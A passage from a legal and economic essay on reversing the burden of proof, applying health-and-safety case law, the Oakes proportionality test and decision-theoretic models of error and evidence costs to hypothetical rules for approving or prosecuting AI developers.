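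That last reason disappeared in 2008, when Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years. The House of Lords approved *Davies* anyway in *R v Chargot* later that year. In the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a care-home company and its director challenged the reverse burden again after a resident died from scalding bathwater. They argued that inspectors now had ample investigative powers and that both sides routinely call expert witnesses. The Court considered itself bound by *Chargot* and hardly discussed whether they were right. *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (Green and Moody, 2021) reports that about 8 per cent of health and safety convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody. English law therefore permits the result that Lamer considered unacceptable.

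### Accepting the terms of a trade

Courts in both countries relied on the licensing argument, which holds that someone who chooses to enter a regulated trade, usually for profit, must accept its rules. Glover takes this furthest, arguing that courts should normally presume a legal burden is justified whenever a person voluntarily takes up a lawful activity that poses a serious danger to the public. His argument fits *Sheldrake* especially well because drivers hold licences. Justice Cory used the licensing argument in *Wholesale Travel* and added that regulation protects people who cannot easily protect themselves.

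By itself, the licensing argument would let a legislature attach almost any burden to any trade and claim that everyone who entered had agreed to it. A restaurant owner who accepts hygiene inspections has not obviously agreed to be convicted despite a reasonable doubt, so we still need a reason why that term is fair. Allen (2021), in *Reconciling Reverse Burdens of Proof with the Presumption of Innocence*, rejects such bargains altogether because he thinks an accused person should never have to prove a fact that bears on guilt.

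The argument also fits some defendants better than others. The worry that only the defendant has the relevant expertise makes more sense for a chemical manufacturer than for a plant-hire firm, since a safety inspector probably understands the risks of reversing diggers well. A small firm may take good care without keeping the records to prove it. Courts can ask less of such a firm when they decide what care was reasonable, but the firm still loses if it cannot show what it did.

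Individual officers raise another difficulty because the company chooses the trade, but only its people can go to prison, and some of them have little influence over what it does. Dickson quoted an English judge's warning that punishing a man for the act of someone he could not control means "pouncing on the most convenient victim". English law partly addresses this problem by requiring proof that a director consented to the company's offence, connived at it or was neglectful.

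Someone who entered a field before the legislature regulated it has not accepted the terms of regulation either. Hunting wild mammals with dogs was lawful in England until the Hunting Act 2004 banned it, with some exemptions. In *DPP v Wright*, the High Court refused to treat the offence as "mere regulatory criminality", although the only penalties were a fine and forfeiture. It placed only an evidential burden on a hunter who claimed an exemption. This objection weakens with time, because anyone who carries on after the law changes knows the new terms. An AI company can decide not to train its next model under those terms, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

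### Railroads and coal dust

American courts have also reviewed presumptions against companies in civil cases, where the stakes are money, and have mainly asked whether the presumption makes sense. In *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910), a case about the death of a railroad foreman, the US Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that presumed an injury caused by a moving train was due to the railroad's carelessness. The Court required only "some rational connection" between the proven fact and the presumed one, and a fair chance for the railroad to answer. The railroad only had to produce some evidence of care. The presumption then vanished, and the jury decided the case on all the evidence.

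The railroad won in *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929). A train had hit a truck at a level crossing in Georgia and killed the driver, and state law again presumed that the railroad was careless. The Court struck down the presumption because a collision at a crossing does not show whether the railroad, the driver or nobody was to blame. Georgia's law also put a heavier burden on the railroad than Mississippi's had, because jurors could weigh the presumption as evidence and it prevailed unless the railroad's evidence outweighed it.

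*Henderson* would probably not help a company much today. In *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), a welfare case, the Court wrote that outside criminal law, who bears the burden of persuasion is normally not a significant constitutional question. The same year, in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.*, it upheld several presumptions that helped coal miners claim compensation from their employers for black lung disease. One was the ten-year presumption from Ondecko's case. Coal operators argued that ten years was arbitrary. The Court disagreed because everyone accepted that breathing coal dust causes the disease and that longer exposure makes it more likely, and Congress did not have to prove that ten years was exactly right.

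The Court even upheld an irrebuttable presumption that a miner with the most advanced form of the disease was totally disabled. It reasoned that Congress could have chosen to compensate those miners whether or not they could still work. The operators also had to pay miners who had left the industry before the statute existed. The Court accepted this as a way of spreading the cost of the disease to the companies that had profited from the miners' work. But it said it would hesitate to justify such retrospective liability on grounds of deterrence or blame.

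### The benzene case

A legislature's freedom to reverse the burden of proof does not automatically extend to its regulators. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came mostly from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. The agency assumed that any amount of a cancer-causing chemical was unsafe unless someone proved otherwise, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could manage.

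The US Supreme Court set the new limit aside by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that the agency first had to show that a significant risk probably existed at the old limit. He allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions in interpreting the evidence and did not require precise calculations. For example, he thought a one-in-a-billion chance of death from drinking chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol fumes. Justice Marshall wrote in dissent that this put the burden of medical uncertainty "squarely on the shoulders of the American worker".

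The decision rested on the wording of the statute. As Stevens noted, Congress had made industry prove safety in some other laws on toxic substances, but not in this one. The agency gathered more evidence and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, so the burden of proof delayed the rule by about nine years.

### What carries over to an AI developer

The rule against convicting anyone while a reasonable doubt remains depends heavily on what conviction does to people. Lamer's main objection does not apply if the only penalty is a fine on a company. Stigma also matters less, although Dickson pointed out that even a minor conviction brings some disgrace. An order that keeps a model off the market need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A legislature therefore has much more freedom to place a legal burden on an AI developer than on Lambert or Morrison. But it would lose much of that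 freedom if the developer's engineers or executives could go to prison under the same presumption. Libman's proposal suggests avoiding this by reversing the burden for fines and requiring full proof for prison.

Other limits apply even when prison is not at stake. *Henderson* concerned only money, yet the Court still asked whether the fact triggering the presumption was good evidence of the presumed fact. The coal companies lost because length of exposure did predict disease. A legislature that presumes a model is dangerous because of the amount of computing used to train it should have similar evidence that more computing makes a model more dangerous, even if an American court might not require much.

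The due diligence cases mostly support requiring a company to prove what it did. A developer can show that it tested a model, fixed the faults it found and watched for misuse, but it may not know whether the model is dangerous. Dickson discussed an earlier case in which a fish company had 60,000 pounds of lobsters on its premises and said that it did not know some were undersized. An employee could have measured the lobsters, but no comparable check reveals everything that a frontier model can do. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, discusses a similar problem for businesses that must design safety systems against events nobody has yet identified. A developer that must prove its model safe loses even when nobody could have known whether it was. A duty to take reasonable care can allow for that uncertainty.

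Before the burden shifted, the prosecution also had to prove pollution in *Sault Ste. Marie* and exposure to risk in *Davies*. A presumption that every large model is dangerous would excuse the regulator from any such proof, so it needs a different justification, such as the one for requiring approval of drugs before sale. A legislature could instead follow *Davies* without waiting for a disaster. For example, if the regulator proved that a model gave testers usable instructions for a weapon, the developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more to prevent this.

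Finally, the burden should fall on whoever has control, as it did for the city and its contractor. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user. It loses that power if it publishes the model for anyone to download, but it chose to publish and can fairly be asked to justify that choice. A hospital that rents access to the model controls only its own use, so it should have to prove only that it used the model carefully.

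## Testing whether a presumption against an AI developer is proportionate

A legislature that reverses the burden of proof may have to defend its choice in court. If the reversal limits a constitutional right, courts in Canada, South Africa and much of Europe use a proportionality test to decide whether the limit is justified. Common-law judges most often borrow the Canadian version, which comes from *R. v. Oakes*, the hashish oil case. *Proportionality and precaution* (Friedman and Sangiuliano, 2025) notes that the UK Supreme Court has called this version the clearest in the common-law tradition.

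### The stages of the test

As the Supreme Court of Canada set it out in *Oakes*, the test has four stages:

1. The law's aim must be important enough to override a constitutional right.
2. The law must have a rational connection to that aim, so it cannot be arbitrary or unfair.
3. The law must impair the right "as little as possible". Canadian lawyers call this minimal impairment, and European lawyers call it necessity.
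4. The law's harmful effects must be in proportion to what it achieves.

The government has to prove all this on the balance of probabilities, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the Charter's clause on reasonable limits. A statute that puts a burden of proof on developers can therefore put one on the state too. The state may have trouble meeting it if the evidence about AI is so poor that nobody can say which models are dangerous.

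*So What is the Real Legacy of Oakes?* (Choudhry, 2006) argues that the central difficulty with the *Oakes* test since 1986 has been that it demands "cogent and persuasive" evidence, while governments often legislate on incomplete knowledge. Within ten months, in a case about Sunday closing, the Court softened the test's third stage to require only that a law impair the right as little as is "reasonably possible". When the science is unsettled, the Court now asks whether the government had a reasonable basis for its conclusions. In *Irwin Toy* (1989), for example, it let Quebec ban advertising aimed at children under 13. The evidence was clear that children of six and under could not tell fact from fiction, but experts disagreed about older children. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), by contrast, the Court rejected a rule that commercial signs be only in French, because Quebec had no evidence that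 excluding other languages was necessary.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general clause on limits, so judges who apply it rely on the "reasonable limits" requirement from *Salabiaku*. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2015) quotes Lord Bingham's list of what judges should consider under that requirement: whether the defendant has a chance to rebut the presumption, whether the court can still weigh the evidence for itself, how much is at stake, and how hard the prosecutor's task would be without the presumption. The European Union's Court of Justice uses stages closer to the Canadian ones, and asks whether a measure is suitable, necessary and not excessive.

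The US Bill of Rights has no such clause either, and American judges mostly sort laws into tiers of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, which applies to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding. Ordinary business regulation gets rational-basis review, under which a challenger almost always loses if the law has some reasonable link to a legitimate aim. The choice of tier often decides the case. A Canadian court instead goes through the same stages in each case but varies how strictly it applies them.

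### Three versions of one statute

Imagine a statute about AI models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its trigger is a score above a set mark on a published test of laboratory skills, and it calls a model dangerous if the model gives material help to weapon-makers. The legislature is considering three rules for models that pass the mark:

- Version A: if the model causes grave harm, an executive of the developer is guilty of an offence carrying up to five years in prison, unless the executive proves due care.
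- Version B: the developer may not release the model unless it shows that the model is probably safe.
- Version C: the developer must file the results of specified tests before release. The regulator can then block the model only by proving that it is dangerous.

Courts reach the proportionality test only after finding that a law limits a right. Version A limits the presumption of innocence, as the reversed burden in *Wholesale Travel* did. Under versions B and C, nobody is accused of an offence, so that presumption doesn't apply. Canada's Charter does not protect property or business as such, so a Canadian developer would need to rely on another right, and might argue that publishing a model is a form of expression. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a challenge to version B would be easier to start there.

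### Stating the aim

All three versions would probably pass the first stage, since few aims matter more than preventing mass killing. The wording of the aim still matters, because the Department of Justice Canada warns that courts distrust broad or idealised aims and that a government cannot defend a law by switching to a new purpose later. "Making AI safe" is too vague to be useful in the later stages, because almost any restriction would serve it. "Preventing models from giving material help to weapon-makers" is specific enough for a court to ask whether each version does that. Sparing the regulator work would not normally be a sufficiently important aim.

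### Whether passing the mark indicates danger

The presumption in *Oakes* failed at the second stage because it applied even to people with small amounts of drugs, and possessing a small amount is weak evidence of dealing. Version B could fail in the same way. A court would want to know how many of the models above the mark are dangerous, and the government could find out by having independent testers try to extract weapons help from a sample of them. It should also test models below the mark. If 30 of 40 models above the mark gave material help and only two of 40 below it did, the trigger would be a good indicator of danger. If only two of the 40 above it did, version B would presume danger in 38 models that gave no material help.

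A badly chosen trigger could easily produce the second result. A trigger set at answering undergraduate chemistry questions would catch a homework tutor. One based only on the computing used in training could catch a large weather-forecasting model, which cannot explain how to make anything. An exact statutory number does not solve this problem. In *S v Bhulwana; S v Gwadiso*, South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down a presumption that anyone with more than 115 grams of cannabis was dealing in it.

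A legislature does not have to find the perfect threshold. *Irwin Toy* suggests that a court would accept any threshold within the range where informed experts disagree. A threshold that no expert thought was connected with danger would be harder to defend.

The Supreme Court of Canada later moved part of this inquiry to a later stage in *R. v. Johnson et al* (1994), usually known as *Laba*. The statute in that case made it an offence to buy or sell rock containing precious metals unless the trader established that he owned it or had authority to deal in it. The Court accepted this as a rational way to deter ore theft. Since *Laba*, courts ask at the second stage only whether a presumption is a logical way to pursue the aim, and they consider afterwards how well the proven fact supports the presumed one. The government needs the same evidence in either case, but a Canadian court today might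 pass the homework-tutor trigger at the second stage and reject it at the third, because a higher threshold would catch the dangerous models but not the tutor.

Version A needs different evidence because it presumes carelessness rather than danger. Once the prosecution proves that a model caused grave harm, the law assumes that an executive was at fault unless the executive shows otherwise. That inference is fair if most such disasters follow from skipped tests or ignored warnings, but poor if most happen because skilled attackers get past good safeguards. There may be too few disasters to tell, in which case the government would have to argue from near misses or other industries.

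The trigger can be least precise under Version C, because a developer whose model meets it only has to file test results. It needs to pick out models worth testing, even if most of them turn out to be safe.

The Department of Justice Canada advises that any evidence the government relies on be available in a form the public can see. This is a problem when the evidence is a model's instructions for making a nerve agent. A regulator could publish how many models failed and how testers scored them without publishing the models' answers.

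### Whether version C would serve as well

The reverse onus in *Laba* failed at the third stage. The Court thought an evidential burden would deter theft well enough, so it replaced the words that made the accused prove ownership. The new wording makes a trader guilty "in the absence of evidence which raises a reasonable doubt" about his right to the ore.

The alternative to a legal burden is therefore often a lighter burden rather than none. In a Namibian case, a lower court had deleted the words requiring a buyer of stolen goods to prove that he had good reason to trust the seller. The Supreme Court of Namibia (2015) pointed out that this left a gap, because prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a buyer had no such reason, even if he offered no explanation.

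A government defending version B would have to explain why version C, the lighter burden in the imagined statute, is not enough. Both versions require the developer to test the model and reveal the results. They differ only when the results are inconclusive, because only version C then allows release. The government would need to show that inconclusive results are common, and that enough of the models with such results are dangerous to matter. It could ask experts to decide past releases under both rules, using the original test files, then check which models later turned out to give material help. If version C would have let almost none of those models through, the government would struggle to justify version B.

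The court should compare version B with the best workable form of version C. A rule that let the developer release a model on the day it filed its results would be nearly useless, because a model that people have downloaded cannot be recalled. A better version C would impose a waiting period, let the regulator order further tests, and penalise a developer that hid bad results. A government does not have to accept a substantially less effective alternative, and it might still show that even the improved version C fails for some models, for example because the regulator lacks the staff or computing power to prove anything within the waiting period. A court might reply that the legislature could fund the regulator properly.

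A government that has never made the comparison, or hides it, risks losing in court. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), tobacco companies challenged Canada's near-total ban on cigarette advertising. The government had a study comparing a total ban with a partial one but refused to disclose it. The Court struck down the ban, and Choudhry thinks it did so mainly because it inferred that the study would have hurt the government's case.

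Version A may fail at the same stage. Prosecutors can search a company's records, so an evidential burden on the executive might be enough. A legislature could also keep the legal burden and drop the prison term, or follow Libman and drop the reversal whenever prosecutors seek prison. But in *Wholesale Travel*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by one vote, a legal burden for an offence with a possible five-year sentence, so version A might survive in Canada.

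Version C would have the best chance of all, although it still has drawbacks. In *S v Manamela*, the case about buyers of stolen goods, the Constitutional Court of South Africa found unanimously that pressure to give evidence limited the right to silence and that this limit was justified. An evidential burden can still be heavy for some people. The lawyer defending the lower court's ruling in the Namibian case argued that even the lighter rule would put informal traders at risk. A small developer that cannot afford the specified tests is in a similar position, and a court might expect the state to subsidise testing.

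A court that rejects version B might not convert it into version C. The Canadian judges rewrote the statute in *Laba*, but the South African court in *S v Bhulwana; S v Gwadiso* held that it could not read the cannabis presumption as imposing only an evidential burden, and declared it invalid. A legislature that would accept version C as a fallback should write it into the statute. One model is Canada's *Criminal Code* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985), which presumes that a mine worker who possesses unprocessed valuable minerals stole them or holds them unlawfully, "in the absence of evidence raising a reasonable doubt to the contrary".

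### An exception that nobody can prove

A developer can in theory rebut version B by showing that its model is probably safe, but its ability to do so depends on the tests available and on what the regulator will accept. If no existing test can show that a model is probably safe, version B is a ban, and the government must justify it as one. A ban is much harder to justify at the third stage, because giving developers a real chance of approval would allow safe models to be released while still stopping dangerous ones.

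A court would ask how many developers had applied for the exception, how many had succeeded, and what evidence the successful ones had presented. If the statute is new, the regulator could test the procedure on older models with long records of harmless use. If it refused all of them, that would show that the exception is unavailable in practice. The legislature could prevent this by specifying what evidence is sufficient, such as a failure rate below a stated level in tests by an approved laboratory. Developers would then know what they had to prove, and the state would accept the remaining doubt.

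Version A's exception for due care is easier to prove, but it would become unprovable if the legislature excused only executives who showed that no further precaution could have prevented the harm. After any disaster, someone can think of another precaution. That rule would therefore convict careful executives as well as careless ones. Because taking care would not protect them from conviction, the rule would give executives no more reason to take care than a milder rule would.

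### Whether the gain is worth the cost

The last stage is the only one that takes full account of how badly a law affects people. Courts rarely rely on it. As of December 2024, Department of Justice Canada had identified only one Supreme Court case, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which a law passed every earlier stage and failed at the last.

A court should again compare the law with the alternative. Friedman and Sangiuliano describe the view of Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, that judges should weigh the marginal benefit of a law and the probability of achieving it. For version B, they would weigh the dangerous models it stops that version C would not against the additional safe models it delays or keeps out. The benefit shrinks if anyone can already download an equally capable model. For version A, the court would want evidence that the threat of prison makes executives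 more careful. It would weigh that benefit against the risk of imprisoning careful executives, a risk that could also discourage good people from taking responsibility for safety.

A small probability can be enough if the harm is grave. In *R v Mabior*, the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide when it is a crime not to tell a sexual partner about an infection. It treated a 0.05 to 0.26 per cent risk of transmitting HIV as significant, and endorsed an earlier decision that a 1 to 2.5 per cent risk of transmitting hepatitis C was not. A court could reason similarly about weapons that might kill thousands. But the judges in *Mabior* had studies of transmission rates, and nobody has comparable figures for a new AI model.

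### Objections to the test

Some critics think the last stage requires judges to compare things that have no common measure. Justice Scalia of the US Supreme Court once likened such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Version B seems open to this complaint, since no unit converts a delayed medical tool into a reduced risk of a chemical attack. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy answers that courts can manage with a rough scale of light, moderate and serious. A six-month delay to a slightly better chatbot is a light loss and mass poisoning is a serious harm, so a court can rank them without a common unit. The scale doesn't help when both sides are serious, as when a model might cure a disease but might also help to spread one. An elected legislature has a better claim than a court to choose in such cases. The earlier stages can still help by showing that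 the choice was avoidable.

In practice, judges may defer to the government whenever the subject is technical. Friedman and Sangiuliano find that Canadian courts repeatedly upheld pandemic restrictions on precautionary grounds. They also find earlier decisions hard to reconcile, and quote the legal scholar Guy Davidov's complaint that judges treat deference as "powerful when they want it, meaningless when they don't". In *Thomson Newspapers* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to assume without proof that inaccurate opinion polls mislead voters just before an election. In *Bryan* (2007), it accepted without proof that publishing early results would damage public confidence in the vote.

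Friedman and Sangiuliano would have courts defer more to the government, at every stage of the test, the graver and more likely the harm is. They reject a rival proposal to make the challenger prove that a law is disproportionate, partly because governments usually have more resources. That reason is weaker when the challenger is a large AI company. They also criticise courts that assume the worst case, because the assumption decides the outcome. Assuming the worst is the main danger in AI cases, since a government can describe almost any capable model as a possible cause of catastrophe. Their approach would at least require the government to give some evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. Alexy would instead demand more certain evidence the more seriously a law interferes with a right. Version A would then need the most certain evidence, because it carries a prison term, and version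 C the least. But Friedman and Sangiuliano warn that Alexy's rule could make a severe measure impossible to justify against a grave but uncertain threat.

Finally, the test may give companies little protection. Many of the strongest rights belong to people rather than companies, American courts review most business regulation lightly, and Canadian courts allow some deference even in prosecutions for regulatory offences. In the Sunday closing case, the Supreme Court of Canada warned against letting "better situated individuals" use the Charter to undo laws that protect the less advantaged. An AI developer resisting version B could easily fit that description. Weaker protection is easier to accept when nobody faces prison, and companies can still win, as the tobacco case showed. Legislators can also apply the test before a bill becomes law. At that stage, no company has to invoke a right, and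 legislators need only amend the bill to change version B into version C.

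## How the costs of error and of evidence decide who should bear the burden

A regulator deciding whether an AI system may go on the market can wrongly approve a dangerous system or wrongly refuse a safe one. At the last stage of the proportionality test, judges have to weigh the losses from mistakes like these, but they have no method for calculating the answer. Economists start with how likely each mistake is and how much loss it would cause, and then ask who can produce evidence at the lowest cost.

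### When refusal is the smaller risk

Let *p* be the chance that a system is unsafe, *H* the loss from wrongful approval and *D* the loss from wrongful refusal. A regulator that approves the system expects to lose *p* × *H*. One that refuses it expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *D*. Refusal is therefore better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If *H* is 99 and *D* is 1, the threshold is 1 per cent, so the regulator should refuse even a system that is 98 per cent likely to be safe. If *H* is 9 and *D* is still 1, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent when *H* and *D* are equal, and goes higher when *D* is larger. If a university thinks that punishing an honest student for using AI is nine times as bad as missing a cheat, it should act only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the student cheated.

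The threshold determines both who should bear the legal burden and what the standard of proof should be. If it is 1 per cent, the developer should have to show safety with 99 per cent confidence, and if it is 90 per cent, the accuser should have to prove the accusation with 90 per cent confidence. "More likely than not" is the right standard only if both mistakes are equally harmful, which Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, thinks would be a coincidence. He compares the problem to a doctor's decision about chemotherapy, which depends on how likely the patient is to have cancer, but also on how much the treatment would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one.

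The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *D*. Multiplying both by a thousand does not change it, so high stakes alone do not justify reversing the burden. The losses must also be net. In Kaplow's analysis of licensing, the loss from permitting a harmful activity is its harm minus its benefit. A model that does 100 units of damage and one unit of good therefore has an *H* of 99.

The regulator also needs an estimate of *p*, which depends on how common unsafe systems are as well as on the test result. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, and a test passes 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Then 855 safe models and 10 unsafe ones will pass, so a model that passes still has a 1.2 per cent chance of being unsafe. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the regulator should refuse it. If only 40 of the 1,000 were unsafe, the chance would be 0.9 per cent and the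 regulator should approve the model. Kaplow argues that a licensing authority, like a doctor, would make worse decisions if it ignored these background rates, though some lawyers dislike using them.

He limits this reasoning to decisions about future conduct. When a court punishes past conduct, the punishment matters mainly because the prospect of it affects how other people behave. A lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones. The formula therefore suits a rule that a developer must prove safety before release, but poorly suits one that sends an executive to prison after a disaster. If people can already get an equally capable model elsewhere, *H* is smaller, but so is *D*, because honest users can switch to it.

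### What waiting is worth

The regulator can often wait for evidence before deciding. The analysis so far has covered only approval and permanent refusal. Suppose *H* is 99, *D* is 1 and the chance of danger is 0.5 per cent. Approval has an expected loss of about 0.5 and permanent refusal a loss of about 1, so approval is the better of the two. But if a six-month delay would lose only a tenth of the system's value and would reveal whether it is safe, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.1. The loss from delay replaces *D* in the formula, so waiting is better than approval when the chance of danger is above about 0.1 per cent. If the delay exposed only half of the unsafe systems, that threshold would be about 0.2 per cent.

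Irreversibility matters because it determines whether the regulator can learn about a model after release instead of before. If a model runs on its developer's servers and the developer could shut it down after a loss of 4, *H* is 4 and the threshold is 20 per cent. If the developer publishes the same model for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it, so *H* stays at 99 and the threshold at 1 per cent. A legislature could reasonably put a legal burden on a developer who wants to publish a model. For a developer who keeps the model on its own servers, it could leave the burden on the regulator or set a much lower standard.

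Delaying a model's release has no value if nobody learns anything during the delay. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that the effects of generative AI depend on how people come to use it, that rules cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. If she is right, society will learn little about those effects by leaving a model unused for six months. That supports releasing a model to a limited number of users first, if the harm they could do with it is also limited. Her argument is a weak reason to publish a model that might help someone make a weapon, since testers can look for that ability before release.

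### How a burden produces evidence

The formula takes the evidence as given, but the amount of evidence depends partly on who must produce it. Suppose release is worth 10 to a developer whether or not its system is safe, because other people would suffer most of the harm. If the regulator bears the burden and has no evidence, the developer can release the system untested and gain the full 10. Testing would cost money and might produce evidence the regulator could use. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) calls the result "strategic ignorance", a term from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner.

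Now suppose the developer may release the system only if it passes the test described above, which a safe system passes 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent. Each developer knows whether its system is safe. It expects to gain 9 minus the cost of the test if the system is safe, and 2 minus that cost if it is unsafe.

| Cost of the test | Expected gain with a safe system | Expected gain with an unsafe system | Who applies |
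|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | Both |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | Only developers of safe systems |
| 10 | −1 | −8 | Nobody |

When the evidence costs 3, the burden deters developers of unsafe systems from applying, and only safe systems reach the regulator. The regulator must still reject any system that fails. If it approved every applicant because only safe systems apply, a developer with an unsafe system would pay 3 to gain 10. The rule therefore keeps out the one safe system in ten that fails. When the evidence costs 10, nobody applies, so the rule keeps every system off the market, including the safe ones, and the regulator learns nothing from the lack of applications.

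The sorting is less reliable than it appears in the table. If release is worth 100, a developer with an unsafe system expects a net gain of 17 from a test that costs 3, so it applies. Kaplow points out that an application cost screens out people who have little to gain, who need not be the dangerous ones. A flat cost may therefore stop a small developer with a safe product while barely affecting a large company with an unsafe one. A penalty for failing would work better, because unsafe systems fail more often. With a penalty of 25 on top of the test's cost, a developer expects to lose 3 if its system is unsafe and to gain 84.5 if it is safe.

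Developers may also not know whether their system is safe. If the test costs 3 and release is worth 10, a developer gains on average by applying whenever it thinks its system has more than a one-in-seven chance of being safe. The burden then deters only developers who already believe their system is probably dangerous. It still makes the others run the test, which may be more useful than deterrence when even the developer is unsure.

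### Who can produce the evidence most cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which party should have to present evidence if the aim is to spend as little as possible on producing it. In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only when the evidence supports its case, and its opponent presents nothing. The expected cost of giving a party the burden is therefore the cost of its evidence multiplied by the probability that the evidence supports its case.

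The burden should sometimes fall on the party whose evidence costs more. Suppose it costs a developer 3 to show that a model is safe and a regulator 12 to show that one is dangerous, and that 10 per cent of models are dangerous. If developers bear the burden, the nine in ten with safe models each spend 3, an average of 2.7 per model. If the regulator bears it, it spends 12 on one model in ten, an average of 1.2. The regulator should bear the burden in this example because most models never need a case brought against them.

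But Hay and Spier assume that both sides already know what the evidence shows. An AI regulator usually does not, so it would have to test every model, at a cost of 12 each. Hay and Spier make a similar point about judges who investigate for themselves, since these judges must gather evidence whichever way it turns out. Even a developer that knows no more than the regulator would spend only 3 per model. When the developer can test more cheaply and the regulator cannot tell in advance which models to suspect, the developer should have the duty to test. That could change if the regulator built one good test and ran it on hundreds of models, since its cost per model might then fall below 3. It could recover that cost through a fee.

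A trigger can also change who should bear the burden. In one of their examples, 90 per cent of people obey the law and the plaintiff's evidence costs 50 per cent more than the defendant's. The plaintiff should keep the burden unless the facts the court already knows are more than six times as likely when the defendant has broken the law as when the defendant has obeyed it. A surgical instrument left inside a patient would meet that test if careful surgeons almost never leave one behind, but a failed operation might not. The laboratory-skills score in the imagined statute would have to meet the same test.

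A court can also learn from a party's silence. Hay and Spier imagine an undisputed videotape, seen by both parties but not by the court, that shows whether the defendant was careful. If everyone expects a silent defendant to lose, a careful defendant will play the tape, so the court can infer carelessness from silence whatever standard it applies. An evidential burden on an AI developer would work the same way, as long as the test is cheap compared with the value of release. At the table's cost of 10, a developer would stay silent even if its system were safe.

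Economists disagree about whether the burden of proof affects how careful people are. In Hay and Spier's model it does not, provided the evidence is accurate and the law demands a sensible level of care, because careless defendants lose whoever bears the burden. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. This finding counts against making developers prove due care after an accident. It matters less for approval before release, where the main question is what the system will do.

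### When the developer chooses what to show

A developer might show the regulator only its favourable results. An unsafe system passes the test 20 per cent of the time, but if the developer can privately run ten independent versions of the test, the chance of at least one pass is 89 per cent, almost the same as a safe system's chance of passing a single test. One pass is then very weak evidence that the system is safe. If each test costs 3, ten attempts would cost more than release is worth, but at 0.2 each they would cost at most 2, and the developer of the unsafe system could expect to gain about 7. Cheap testing therefore supports putting the burden on the developer, but it also makes this kind of cheating affordable.

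Hay and Spier set this problem aside by assuming that if one party shows the court a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. A regulator cannot supply the rest if only the developer knows how many tests were run. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) models civil cases in which the parties can distort evidence. It finds that courts can still give people good reasons to take care but can also settle into bad outcomes, which instructing courts on who bears the burden helps to avoid. For AI, the law would need to set rules for the tests as well. A legislature could require developers to register each test before running it and report every result, or have an outside laboratory choose the questions and run the test once at the developer's expense.

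### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued about the same choice for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify delaying cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage is threatened. In the formula, this means only that the threshold for acting is below 100 per cent, which hardly anyone disputes.

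The strong form of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm, and puts the burden on whoever wants to carry it out. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because refusing something also creates risks. Holding back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others untreated, so a regulator that must avoid every risk can neither approve the drug nor refuse it.

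Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, while neglecting others, such as heatwaves. They also pay too little attention to how unlikely a disaster is and to the side effects of regulation.

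The strong form goes wrong when applied without limits, because it ignores what is lost by refusing a system. In the formula, this amounts to setting *D* at zero. The threshold then falls to zero, and the regulator must refuse anything with the slightest chance of being unsafe. If a medical AI system would save enough lives to make *D* 33 while *H* remains 99, the threshold is 25 per cent. A regulator can still act when there are risks on both sides if it compares their size, and Sunstein recommends balancing costs against benefits for this reason in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005).

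Sachs defends a narrower version. Only a serious threat would trigger the presumption that an activity needs regulation, and the activity's proponent could rebut that presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable. The legislature would decide what counts as acceptable, and could require the proponent to prove that the benefits outweigh the harms. Until the proponent meets that burden, the law could require a warning or restrict use instead of imposing a ban. Sachs points out that every American state already requires doctors to prove their competence before they practise, although licensing leaves some areas short of doctors. The law can also make exceptions where refusing permission would create its own risks, as when a global treaty banned the insecticide DDT but let countries keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

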